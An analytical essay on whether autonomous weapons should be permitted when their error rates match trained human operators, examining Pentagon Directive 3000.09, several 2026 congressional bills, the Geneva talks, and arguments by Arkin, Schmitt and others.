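# Human Error Rates as a Legal Standard for Autonomous Weapons

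## Autonomous weapons, error rates and human control

A human-parity standard permits a machine to do a task if its error rate is no higher than that of trained people doing the same task. It would let an armed force use an autonomous weapon, which finds and attacks targets on its own, if the weapon met this standard. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill in the US Senate, contains a version of this test.

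Suppose a crew studies video from an armed drone watching a road and decides which vehicles are military trucks and which belong to farmers. Engineers then fit the drone with software that sorts the vehicles itself, and in trials the software gets fewer of them wrong than the crew did. People can accept these results and still disagree about whether the air force may now send the drone out to find and attack trucks with nobody checking its choices. They disagree about whether the results are enough to justify this, and sometimes about what the results show.

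### Which weapons are autonomous

Most American debate uses the definition in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The definition includes "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which a supervisor can stop, since they will fire if the supervisor does nothing.

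A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only an individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has chosen. One particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The weapon may still track, identify and rank vehicles, time the shot and steer the missile by itself. So the drone over the road is semi-autonomous when a crew member points at a truck and the drone flies to it, and autonomous when the crew member tells it to hit military trucks and leaves it to find them.

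The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks because it depends partly on users' intentions. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only the targets they selected. A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that only those targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could therefore be classed differently if two units fire it in different ways.

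Not everyone uses the Pentagon's wording. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without a human operator. Read literally, the "or" means the bill covers even a weapon that only identifies targets by itself. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

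The best-known American example of software that only recommends targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It analyses intelligence and assesses what to strike, and a person then orders the attack. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it appears not to cover such a planning tool, although it would cover the same function inside a weapon. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced, addresses this gap by listing target recommendation as a high-consequence use of AI, separate from autonomous weapons.

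A targeting recommendation can lead to an attack in only a few steps. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the New Yorker found that a Maven user needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The same article covers a strike on a school in Iran that killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, has argued that Maven marked the school as a target based on old information from when it was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. If he is right, people acted on a mistaken recommendation, and a human-parity standard that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied.

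### What an error rate is

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Both errors and opportunities have to be defined, and the definitions can determine whether humans or autonomous weapons have the lower rate.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass along the road, 100 military and 900 civilian, and the crew and the drone each have to sort them. A false positive is a civilian vehicle that the observer takes for a military one, and a false negative is a military vehicle that the observer fails to recognise. The figures below are invented.

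| | Crew | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, out of 900 civilian vehicles | 18 (2%) | 27 (3%) |
| False negatives, out of 100 military vehicles | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| All errors, out of 1,000 vehicles | 38 (3.8%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Civilian share of the vehicles marked as military | 18 of 98 (18%) | 27 of 122 (22%) |

The drone in the opening example misidentifies vehicles less often overall than its crew does. However, it mistakes 50% more civilian vehicles for military ones. Its overall error rate is lower because it misses far fewer actual military trucks.

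The overall error rate also depends on the share of vehicles that are military. If the same crew and drone worked on a quieter front, where only 10 in 1,000 vehicles are military, and their false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, the crew would make about 22 errors and the drone about 30. The drone would then do worse than the crew, although it did better in the earlier comparison. If a law used the term "error rate" without specifying which fraction it meant, it would leave a lot of discretion to whoever designed the trial. Attacks can also go wrong in ways other than misidentifying a vehicle.

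The crew's figure in such a comparison is the human baseline. The table gives this figure, but in practice someone has to measure it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, or at what moment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for not clearing up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and discussed this phrase in particular. CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, noted that the revision left the phrase unchanged and that it had long been a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations.

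The directive sets conditions, most of them procedural, on weapons that fire without a person's approval. It does not ban them, though it is sometimes taken to. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, told them that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Testers must test the weapon in realistic settings against an enemy who adapts. The results have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or seek further input from an operator. Operators need an interface they can understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Lawyers review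 each weapon before it enters service.

Three senior officials must also review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before any unit receives it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the general duty to leave room for human judgment.

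The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical error limit. It tells officials to reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and adds that this does not mean driving risk to zero by never firing. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to hit, and the term includes civilian damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department's public summary is no more exact. It requires the weapon to have shown "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions. One clause of the directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so numbers may exist for particular weapons.

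It also contains no comparison with human performance. Its definition of "failure" lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes, along with jamming, decoys and software bugs, so the operator is part of the system under test. A human-parity standard would instead separate the operator from the system and measure the system against human performance. That would be a new kind of rule in American weapons policy rather than a stricter version of the present one.

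The directive may have changed. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. As of early October, there is no confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the basis for argument.

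The order came during a wider loosening of limits on military AI. In January, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

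Some in Congress would rather keep the 2023 directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to express concern about a rapid update and to ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, persuaded the Senate Armed Services Committee to write the directive into the annual defence bill. Small Wars Journal notes that this would effectively override the president's order if the provision becomes law.

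### The duties of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds American forces regardless of Pentagon policy, including the next version of the directive. Three of its duties come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

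None of these duties has a permitted error rate. Sorting trucks from tractors bears most directly on distinction. Proportionality requires weighing two unlike things, and it is much less obvious how to score those judgments as right or wrong.

### Performance, control and accountability

The debate over autonomous weapons often conflates how well a weapon performs, who directs it, and who is accountable for the harm it does. When a human crew operates the weapon, the three are closely linked, because the same people look at a truck, decide to fire on it, and face the inquiry if it turns out to have belonged to a farmer.

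Software makes accuracy, human control and responsibility for mistakes separate problems. A drone can have an excellent trial record but no radio link through which anyone could recall it. Another can obey every recall order and still mistake tractors for rocket launchers. Even a drone that performs well under close supervision will eventually kill the wrong people, and the squadron commander, the official who approved the weapon and the company that trained its software may then each have a reasonable case that the others are to blame.

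Official texts treat reliability, control and accountability separately. The White House's June memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a weapon can have either without the other. Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate has separate requirements for realistic testing, for procedures that let operators override or stop the system, and for the Pentagon to identify the accountable decision-makers to Congress. Schiff's Senate bill addresses blame most directly, making a designated commander accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The commander may not be the right person to hold accountable, however. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous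 a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome.

Public debate tends to confuse accuracy with accountability and human control. People who worry that nobody will be held responsible for a wrongful strike are told that the machine is more accurate than a tired gunner. That may be true, but it does not settle who would be responsible. Similarly, a promise to keep a human in the loop does not establish how often the human and the machine together will hit the wrong vehicle.

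The main positions differ on how far an error rate can determine whether an autonomous weapon should be permitted. Defenders of the human-parity standard hold that the law should permit a machine that errs no more often than the people it replaces. Critics concerned with accountability hold that a low error rate does not make anyone answerable for the remaining errors. Others hold that the decision to kill belongs to people even if a machine would err far less often. Some would require both a performance test and human command, and would not let either make up for the lack of the other.

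## How the standard has been written into bills

Of the military AI bills that members of Congress put forward in 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to a pure human-parity standard. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons, but would have to certify that the weapon errs no more often than trained people do.

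### The dispute with Anthropic

Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill on 17 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company's refusal covered fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Two of the three bans in Slotkin's bill concern much the same uses, although the bill does not mention Anthropic.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because, it argued, present AI models were not reliable enough for the job. It did not rule out such weapons permanently. That objection no longer applies once the models are reliable enough, so someone has to decide how reliable they must be. Whether or not Slotkin had the company's argument in mind, her waiver sets that threshold by requiring the weapon to be as good as trained operators.

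Her office defended the ban on different grounds. Its summary of the bill, the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*, argues that people must remain accountable for decisions about lethal force, and that militaries must reserve some decisions for humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The summary does not mention the waiver, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. If humans should make a decision no matter how well a machine would make it, good test results do not justify an exception.

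### What the secretary could waive

The bill takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, which doesn't specify how much judgment is required. A weapon that picks its own targets can therefore comply with the ban if the Pentagon considers that commanders used enough judgment in deciding where and when to release it, and that people supervise it sufficiently. It then needs no waiver, and nobody has to compare it with a human crew.

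The secretary needs the waiver only for a weapon that lacks the appropriate level of human judgment or supervision, so the human-parity test applies only to those weapons. The Pentagon decides, at least initially, which weapons these are. The test might rarely be used, because officials would have an incentive to conclude that the human role was adequate and so avoid certifying an error rate.

When used, Slotkin's waiver would permit more than the directive's own waiver, which leaves in place the general duty to allow for human judgment. Slotkin's would lift the statutory version of that duty. It might also lift a second requirement in the same paragraph of the bill, that all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons be consistent with the 2023 directive, because the waiver covers "the prohibitions" in that paragraph, in the plural. The directive would remain department policy, but the department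 can rewrite it.

### Certification, duration and notice

The secretary must personally sign the certification and send it to the congressional defence committees. It must state that "extraordinary circumstances" bearing on national security make the waiver necessary, and that the weapon meets the error test. The bill does not define extraordinary circumstances, and in a war almost any secretary could claim them. Still, requiring them offers the best way to reconcile the waiver with the summary from Slotkin's office. On this reading, the emergency justifies the exception and the error test limits what the secretary may do under it, so human parity is necessary for a waiver but not sufficient.

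The official who wants the weapon would also certify it, and nobody outside the secretary's office would have to verify the comparison. The bill requires results from realistic testing, but it does not specify who should run the tests, work out the human rate, or confirm that the two figures are comparable.

A waiver lasts up to a year, and the secretary may renew it for up to another year. The text does not clearly limit the number of renewals. If there is no limit, a waiver could become a standing permission. The secretary would apparently still have to certify both conditions each time, and it would be difficult to call the circumstances extraordinary by the fourth or fifth renewal.

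The secretary must send Congress a full notice within five days after issuing the waiver, by which time the weapon may already have been used. The bill gives Congress no vote, so members who objected would have to pass a new law, probably over the president's veto. The secretary must also notify Congress within five days after any modification that substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. This is sensible because a software update can quickly change an error rate. But this notice also comes after the change, and the bill does not clearly require a new waiver.

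Besides error rates, the notice must include the reasons for the waiver, the area and period of use, the steps taken to limit unintended attacks, the procedures for switching functions on and off, and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. Some human control could therefore remain under a waiver.

The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex, which could contain both error rates. A defence department would prefer not to disclose how often trained American crews attack the wrong target. The public could learn that a weapon had matched its human operators without learning how well either performed.

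### Two versions of the test

The bill contains two versions of the error test. The certification concerns the probability that the weapon produces "a result inconsistent with commander intent", meaning a result other than the one the commander authorised. The test results for the notice to Congress must also cover misidentified targets and unintended actions. Both versions compare the weapon with the "documented error rate of trained human operators performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions."

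The same drone could pass under one version of the standard and fail under another, depending on which errors count. Suppose a hypothetical drone encounters 1,000 vehicles in trials. In 20 cases it attacks a real military truck outside the area its commander set. In another 30 it mistakes a tractor for a truck but corrects itself before firing. Human crews have a documented error rate of 4%, or 40 in 1,000.

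| Way of counting | Drone's failures | Crew's errors | Drone passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification: results against commander intent | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Notice: all failures added together | 50 | 40 | No |
| Notice: each kind of failure compared separately | 20 and 30 | 40 | Yes |

The bill allows either way of counting for the notice. It also leaves open whether the crew's 4% should include mistakes the crew caught in time. If the 4% excludes them, the second row compares two different things.

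The certification is the condition for the waiver, and the test results may follow up to five days later. A weapon could therefore receive its waiver under the narrower test while failing the broader one. The secretary could not then send Congress the results the bill requires, but the bill specifies no consequence for this.

Neither version directly measures compliance with the law of war, but the notice must include safeguards against unintended engagements. If a commander intends an unlawful attack and the weapon carries it out perfectly, the attack does not count as an error in the certification, even though the law would still forbid it.

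The bill provides for waivers at two stages, "formal development" and fielding, which match the two reviews in Directive 3000.09. The notice for either waiver must include results from developmental and operational testing, but there may be no finished weapon to test when formal development begins. The secretary could offer results from a prototype, a simulation or a related weapon, but these might be weak evidence of how the weapon that soldiers eventually receive would perform. If Congress insisted on real operational results, a development waiver would often be impossible.

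It is also unclear why anyone would need a development waiver, since the ban covers the "employment of lethal force", which does not include designing a weapon. The drafters may have carried over the directive's two stages without adjusting the rest of the clause.

### Coons and Reed's "safer and more reliable" exemption

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, proposed a different comparison in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Their bill would require people to exercise appropriate judgment over autonomous weapons and monitor them consistently, and would require the weapons to be reviewed before development and again before fielding. It exempts certain weapons from these duties, including some that no human continuously monitors.

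| | Slotkin's waiver | Coons and Reed's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is compared with | Trained operators doing equivalent work | Approved alternative systems under continuous human supervision |
| It must be | No more prone to error | "Safer and more reliable for the intended use" |
| Emergency required | Yes | No |
| Role of Congress | Receives notice within five days after issue | Receives notice, and any one defence committee can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days |
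| Duration | Up to a year, renewable | No limit stated |

Coons and Reed's comparison is closer to the choice a commander faces. An air force that decides against an unsupervised drone will probably send a supervised one, rather than a crew with no software. Coons and Reed's test is also harder to pass if supervised drones make fewer mistakes than unaided crews. It requires the new weapon to do better than supervised drones, not just as well.

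The exemption is vaguer, though, because it does not require documented error rates on either side of the comparison or list which failures count. "Safer" could mean safer for civilians or safer for the American troops who no longer have to go near the target. It is also unclear what happens on a new mission for which no supervised system has been approved. The secretary would have nothing to compare the weapon with, and could treat this as an automatic pass or failure.

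The larger difference between the bills is which requirements they lift once a weapon meets the standard. Coons and Reed's exemption lifts the duties to monitor the weapon and put it through further reviews, but not their bill's separate ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Slotkin's waiver would let good performance replace human judgment altogether, but only temporarily and in extraordinary circumstances.

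The testing rules in Coons and Reed's draft apply to systems covered by the bill's general policy, and exempt weapons fall outside that policy. Read literally, the draft means that a weapon exempted for its reliability would not be subject to the rules for checking that it stays reliable after a software change.

### Bills that rely on human responsibility

Several other bills from 2026 contain performance requirements, but none lets a weapon qualify by matching a human error rate. They give control to a person or to Congress instead.

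U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has the strictest verification requirements. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's weapons trials, would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision. The review must include an independent team that tries to jam, spoof or otherwise manipulate the weapon. The director must also find that the weapon meets the Pentagon's reliability standards and allows for "ultimate human responsibility", which Kelly defines as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's context, supervise or stop the weapon, and keep its use within the law.

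His definition requires the ability to supervise or stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could therefore build a drone without a radio link and argue that supervision was inappropriate for that design.

Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill relies on a designated commander. If an unmanned weapon loses communications, the bill bars it from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen, however well the weapon performed in tests. The bill exempts some defences against incoming munitions, where there is no time to approve each shot and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt.

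Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a short list of exceptions such as supervised defences that shoot at military objects during a sudden attack. To field anything else, the Pentagon would have to explain why weapons under closer human control could not do the mission, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its authorised missions. The permission would expire after three years. Unlike Slotkin's bill, Gillibrand's would make the Pentagon wait for a vote by Congress, and no error rate would entitle a weapon to approval.

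In the U.S. House of Representatives, Don Beyer drafted the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to check each target against a second source not generated exclusively by AI. Missile defences are exempt. The Pentagon would have to report how far these procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force, which would be useful for judging the bill's drawbacks.

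### What the Senate defence bill kept

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so a provision inside it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Section 1647 of the committee's text deals with autonomous weapons and with AI used in lethal targeting.

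The section keeps Slotkin's three bans in modified form but drops her waiver. The weapons ban still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but no longer includes the words "and supervision".

The committee's text also omits Coons and Reed's exemption. It shares most of its wording with their bill, including the section number it would have in the US Code. But section 1647 replaces the last item in their list of exceptions, weapons that are "safer and more reliable", with weapons that home in on a single target a person has designated. The committee's text contains no comparison with human operators or human-supervised systems.

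The text instead sorts weapons into two levels by the danger they pose if they fail to act as designed. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The section confusingly calls these "levels of human judgment", though they measure danger and mainly determine how much testing a weapon needs. A Level 2 weapon must undergo every listed test, and a Level 1 weapon only those relevant to its functions and environment. Few weapons would seem to belong in Level 1, since the section covers only lethal autonomous weapons and targeting software.

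The committee's reliability standard depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. Before development begins, officials must have plans to test the weapon "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A weapon that could destroy a bus would presumably have to be more reliable than one that could destroy an empty boat, whatever the human error rate for either task. This requires no human baseline, but it leaves officials to decide what is sufficient.

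Section 1647 has a broader scope than Directive 3000.09 but a looser approval process. It covers AI that helps to validate a target or supports the decision to attack it, so it could apply to software such as Maven, which the directive appears not to cover. A single under secretary or another designated official could approve a weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whereas the directive requires approval from three senior officials at each stage. An approval would last three years and extend automatically to any "substantially similar variant". This could be generous for software, since two similar versions may make quite different mistakes.

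The human-parity standard could still return. The bans apply "except as may be provided in another statute", so Congress could pass a waiver like Slotkin's separately. The section's text also describes it as temporary, until the technology has matured enough to need less direct oversight. The text does not define maturity, and matching trained operators would be an obvious definition to propose.

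The section might produce the figures for such a comparison. It would set up a central record of incidents, including cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but never fired, and require regular assessments of how well operators identify targets manually. These provisions, which also appear in Kelly's bill, are meant to improve safety and preserve human skills, but they would also give the Pentagon some of the data needed to apply Slotkin's test, which is written as if the Pentagon already had that data.

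The committee's text was not final, and negotiators could still change or remove section 1647. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes them as still combining the House and Senate versions. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle the authorisation and defence spending bills at the same time. Both reports date from late 2026, and neither shows a final law.

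Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee after the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). Slotkin's and Reed's bills, like all others, will lapse if they have not passed by then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. As chair, Reed would be well placed to revive the "safer and more reliable" exemption if he still wanted it.

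### The Geneva talks

Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The group's mandate did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

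The group's working drafts from 2025 relied on human judgment and control suited to the context, as well as limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it may operate. They did not use a human error rate as a threshold. Under such rules, good test results could help show that a commander was right to rely on a weapon, but the commander would still have a duty to control it.

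## The case for permitting machines that err no more than humans

Defenders of the human-parity standard usually begin with the failings of soldiers. If air crews already attack the wrong trucks, they argue, a drone that does so no more often leaves civilians on the road no worse off, and banning it would not protect them. The best-known version comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who has tried to design armed robots that obey the law of war.

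### Arkin's argument

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually send autonomous robots to fight in them. He asks whether those robots could follow the law of war as well as soldiers do.

He thinks soldiers set a low standard for machines to meet. Much of his evidence comes from a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and Marines reported that they had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged Iraqi property, when they had no need to. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

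The survey also linked misconduct to the strain of combat. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations. Exhaustion adds to this strain. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which 98% of surviving troops had some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous fighting. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law in these conditions, even after training.

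A robot would not be angry or afraid, and it would not need to protect itself. Arkin lists this last advantage first, and it is probably the strongest. When a car speeds towards a soldier at a checkpoint, a bomber may kill him if he waits to see who is inside, but if he fires, he may kill a family that did not see the sign. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so its designers can have it wait.

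Arkin expects other advantages. Robots could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources before firing. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. A robot that worked alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they committed, and its presence might deter some crimes.

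Arkin wants robots to outperform human soldiers in comparable circumstances, because fewer civilians would then die. He doesn't expect the robots to behave perfectly. On this view, it would be a mistake to reject a robot for killing some civilians by accident if the soldiers used in its place would kill more.

Some of these advantages come from removing the soldier from danger, which does not require autonomy. A crew watching the road through a drone's camera is already safe and can wait. Arkin mentions abuses by the crews of remotely operated drones and worries that distance makes killing easier. For these weapons, his case has to rest on better sensors, faster processing and the absence of anger and preconceptions.

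Another limitation of the survey is that it measures attitudes and deliberate mistreatment, not the error rate in Slotkin's bill. Its figures give good reason to doubt that human involvement guarantees humane conduct, but they do not show how often a trained crew misidentifies a target, for example by mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher.

Robots would not remove every cause of atrocity. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, but several, such as ethnic cleansing or the belief that terror will help win, are often policies rather than lapses by exhausted troops. Arkin is right that designers need not build such motives into a robot, but a government that had them could still choose the robot's targets.

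Arkin acknowledges that his argument is conditional. When he wrote, researchers still had to build perception software better than people at telling fighters from civilians, turn the law into rules a machine could apply, and find a way to make clear who was responsible for a robot's actions. He thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. In a later essay, he disclosed that the U.S. Army Research Office had partly funded his work.

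### The argument from equal conduct

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, made a legal version of the argument in reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) begins by distinguishing unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. Biological weapons are always illegal, while a rifle is a legal weapon that can be used illegally, for example to shoot a civilian.

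Schmitt puts most autonomous weapons in the same category as the rifle. Even a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert with no civilian vehicles. A commander who released the same weapon over a road with military and civilian traffic would break the law. The legality of the attack depends on what the commander knew, what the weapon could do and who was nearby, not on whether a person or a computer finally selected the target.

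The law also requires attackers to act reasonably but does not require them to be infallible, and Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of holding machines to a higher standard. The organisation had objected that enemies could fool an autonomous weapon by hiding their guns. He replies that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody concludes from this that weapons with human operators are illegal.

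He also doubts that a human operator makes an attack safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was diving to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case illustrates how people can ignore accurate information, but an autonomous weapon would have needed more than a correct altitude reading to recognize the aircraft as an airliner.

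Some legal duties are harder to transfer to software. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt thinks engineers could set a level of certainty below which the weapon will not fire, but he expects the level to be hard to choose because the right one varies with the situation. Proportionality is harder still, because he considered it unlikely that machines would soon be able to judge a target's military value robustly. People could instead judge proportionality in advance by setting a conservative limit on civilian harm, such as a maximum for destroying one tank, and letting the weapon adjust it within rules they had approved.

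The most important part of the legal argument is the duty of precaution, which extends to the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander can destroy a convoy with either an autonomous drone or a piloted aircraft. The two are equally likely to succeed, and the pilot would face little danger. Schmitt holds that using the drone would be illegal if the commander expects it to kill five civilians and the aircraft to kill two.

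If the drone would instead kill two people and the aircraft five, Schmitt argues, a ban on autonomous weapons would put civilians at greater risk, because the commander could lawfully send the aircraft. He does not quite say that the commander would have to use the drone if it were available, but the duty he describes seems to imply it, at least where using the drone is feasible. The duty would require a country to choose properly among the weapons it has, but not to buy such drones.

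Schmitt's test compares the civilian harm a commander should expect from each weapon available for a particular attack, while the test in Slotkin's bill compares error rates. Under Schmitt's test, a drone could match the error rate of trained operators and still be illegal to use if a supervised version was available and would probably kill fewer civilians.

Schmitt goes further and holds that an autonomous weapon may not work alone if another source of information would measurably improve identification and could feasibly be used. His example of such a source is an unmanned aircraft that finds the enemy first. A person checking the drone's video would seem to count too, if the check caught mistakes and there was time for it. The legal argument therefore rules out an automatic preference for human operators, but it does not establish that a machine need only err no more than they do.

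In *Beyond the Ban*, the lawyers Trabucco and Heller also compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers on their ability to comply with humanitarian law. They describe "techno-pessimists" who insist that the weapons will never be able to comply. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller responded to his critics but doubted that they would ever agree with him about the weapons' potential.

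### Wesley and Poynton's article

Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton brought the argument into the congressional debate in 2026 with their Small Wars Journal article *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. They were responding to a House bill that Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced on 17 July. Wesley is a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, which planned the Army's modernisation. Poynton is chief executive of ARCYN Defense, a defence technology company, so he may have a commercial interest in looser rules.

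They warn that the bill could lead to civilian and American deaths if officials read it as rigidly requiring a person to approve each attack as it happens. They imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets its boundaries, its permitted types of target, the certainty it needs before firing and the conditions under which it must abort, and the weapon records everything it does. They contrast this commander with an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target the software has already chosen. The operator's approval might reassure the public without adding any real judgment.

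Wesley and Poynton also point out that the law of war protects civilians without requiring a human to pull the trigger, and that the public has begun to accept driverless taxis because of their safety record. They cite General Mike Murray, the former head of Army Futures Command, who compared tank gunners with software. A young soldier who recognised 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards could qualify as a gunner, whereas experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% accuracy. They ask what we are protecting if we insist on a human when the machine is right 99 times out of 100.

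### Gunners, flash cards and algorithms

The 80% figure was the pass mark, the lowest score the Army would accept, so we cannot treat it as the average score of the soldiers who passed. The Army could have set the same mark even if most gunners recognised 97% of the cards. These figures therefore do not establish that the gunner makes about 17 times as many mistakes as the algorithm, which is the ratio they give at face value.

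The algorithm's figure appears to be closer to a best result, since Asia Times quotes Murray as saying that the algorithms "can get to about" 98.8%. A fair comparison would need the average score of qualified gunners and the algorithm's score on the same pictures. Murray's quoted remarks include neither, and he does not say how many images the algorithm was tested on or how clear they were.

It is also unclear what the test counted as a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) describes the test as telling friend from foe, but in the longer quotation Murray names particular tanks, including the Russian T-72 and T-80 and the American Abrams. A gunner who called a T-72 a T-80 would still know whose tank it probably was, while calling an Abrams a T-72 could lead him to kill other Americans. If the test counted both as mistakes, a single score would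 hide the difference. All the vehicles Murray mentioned were tanks, so we can't infer from the comparison how often the gunner or the algorithm would mistake a bus for one.

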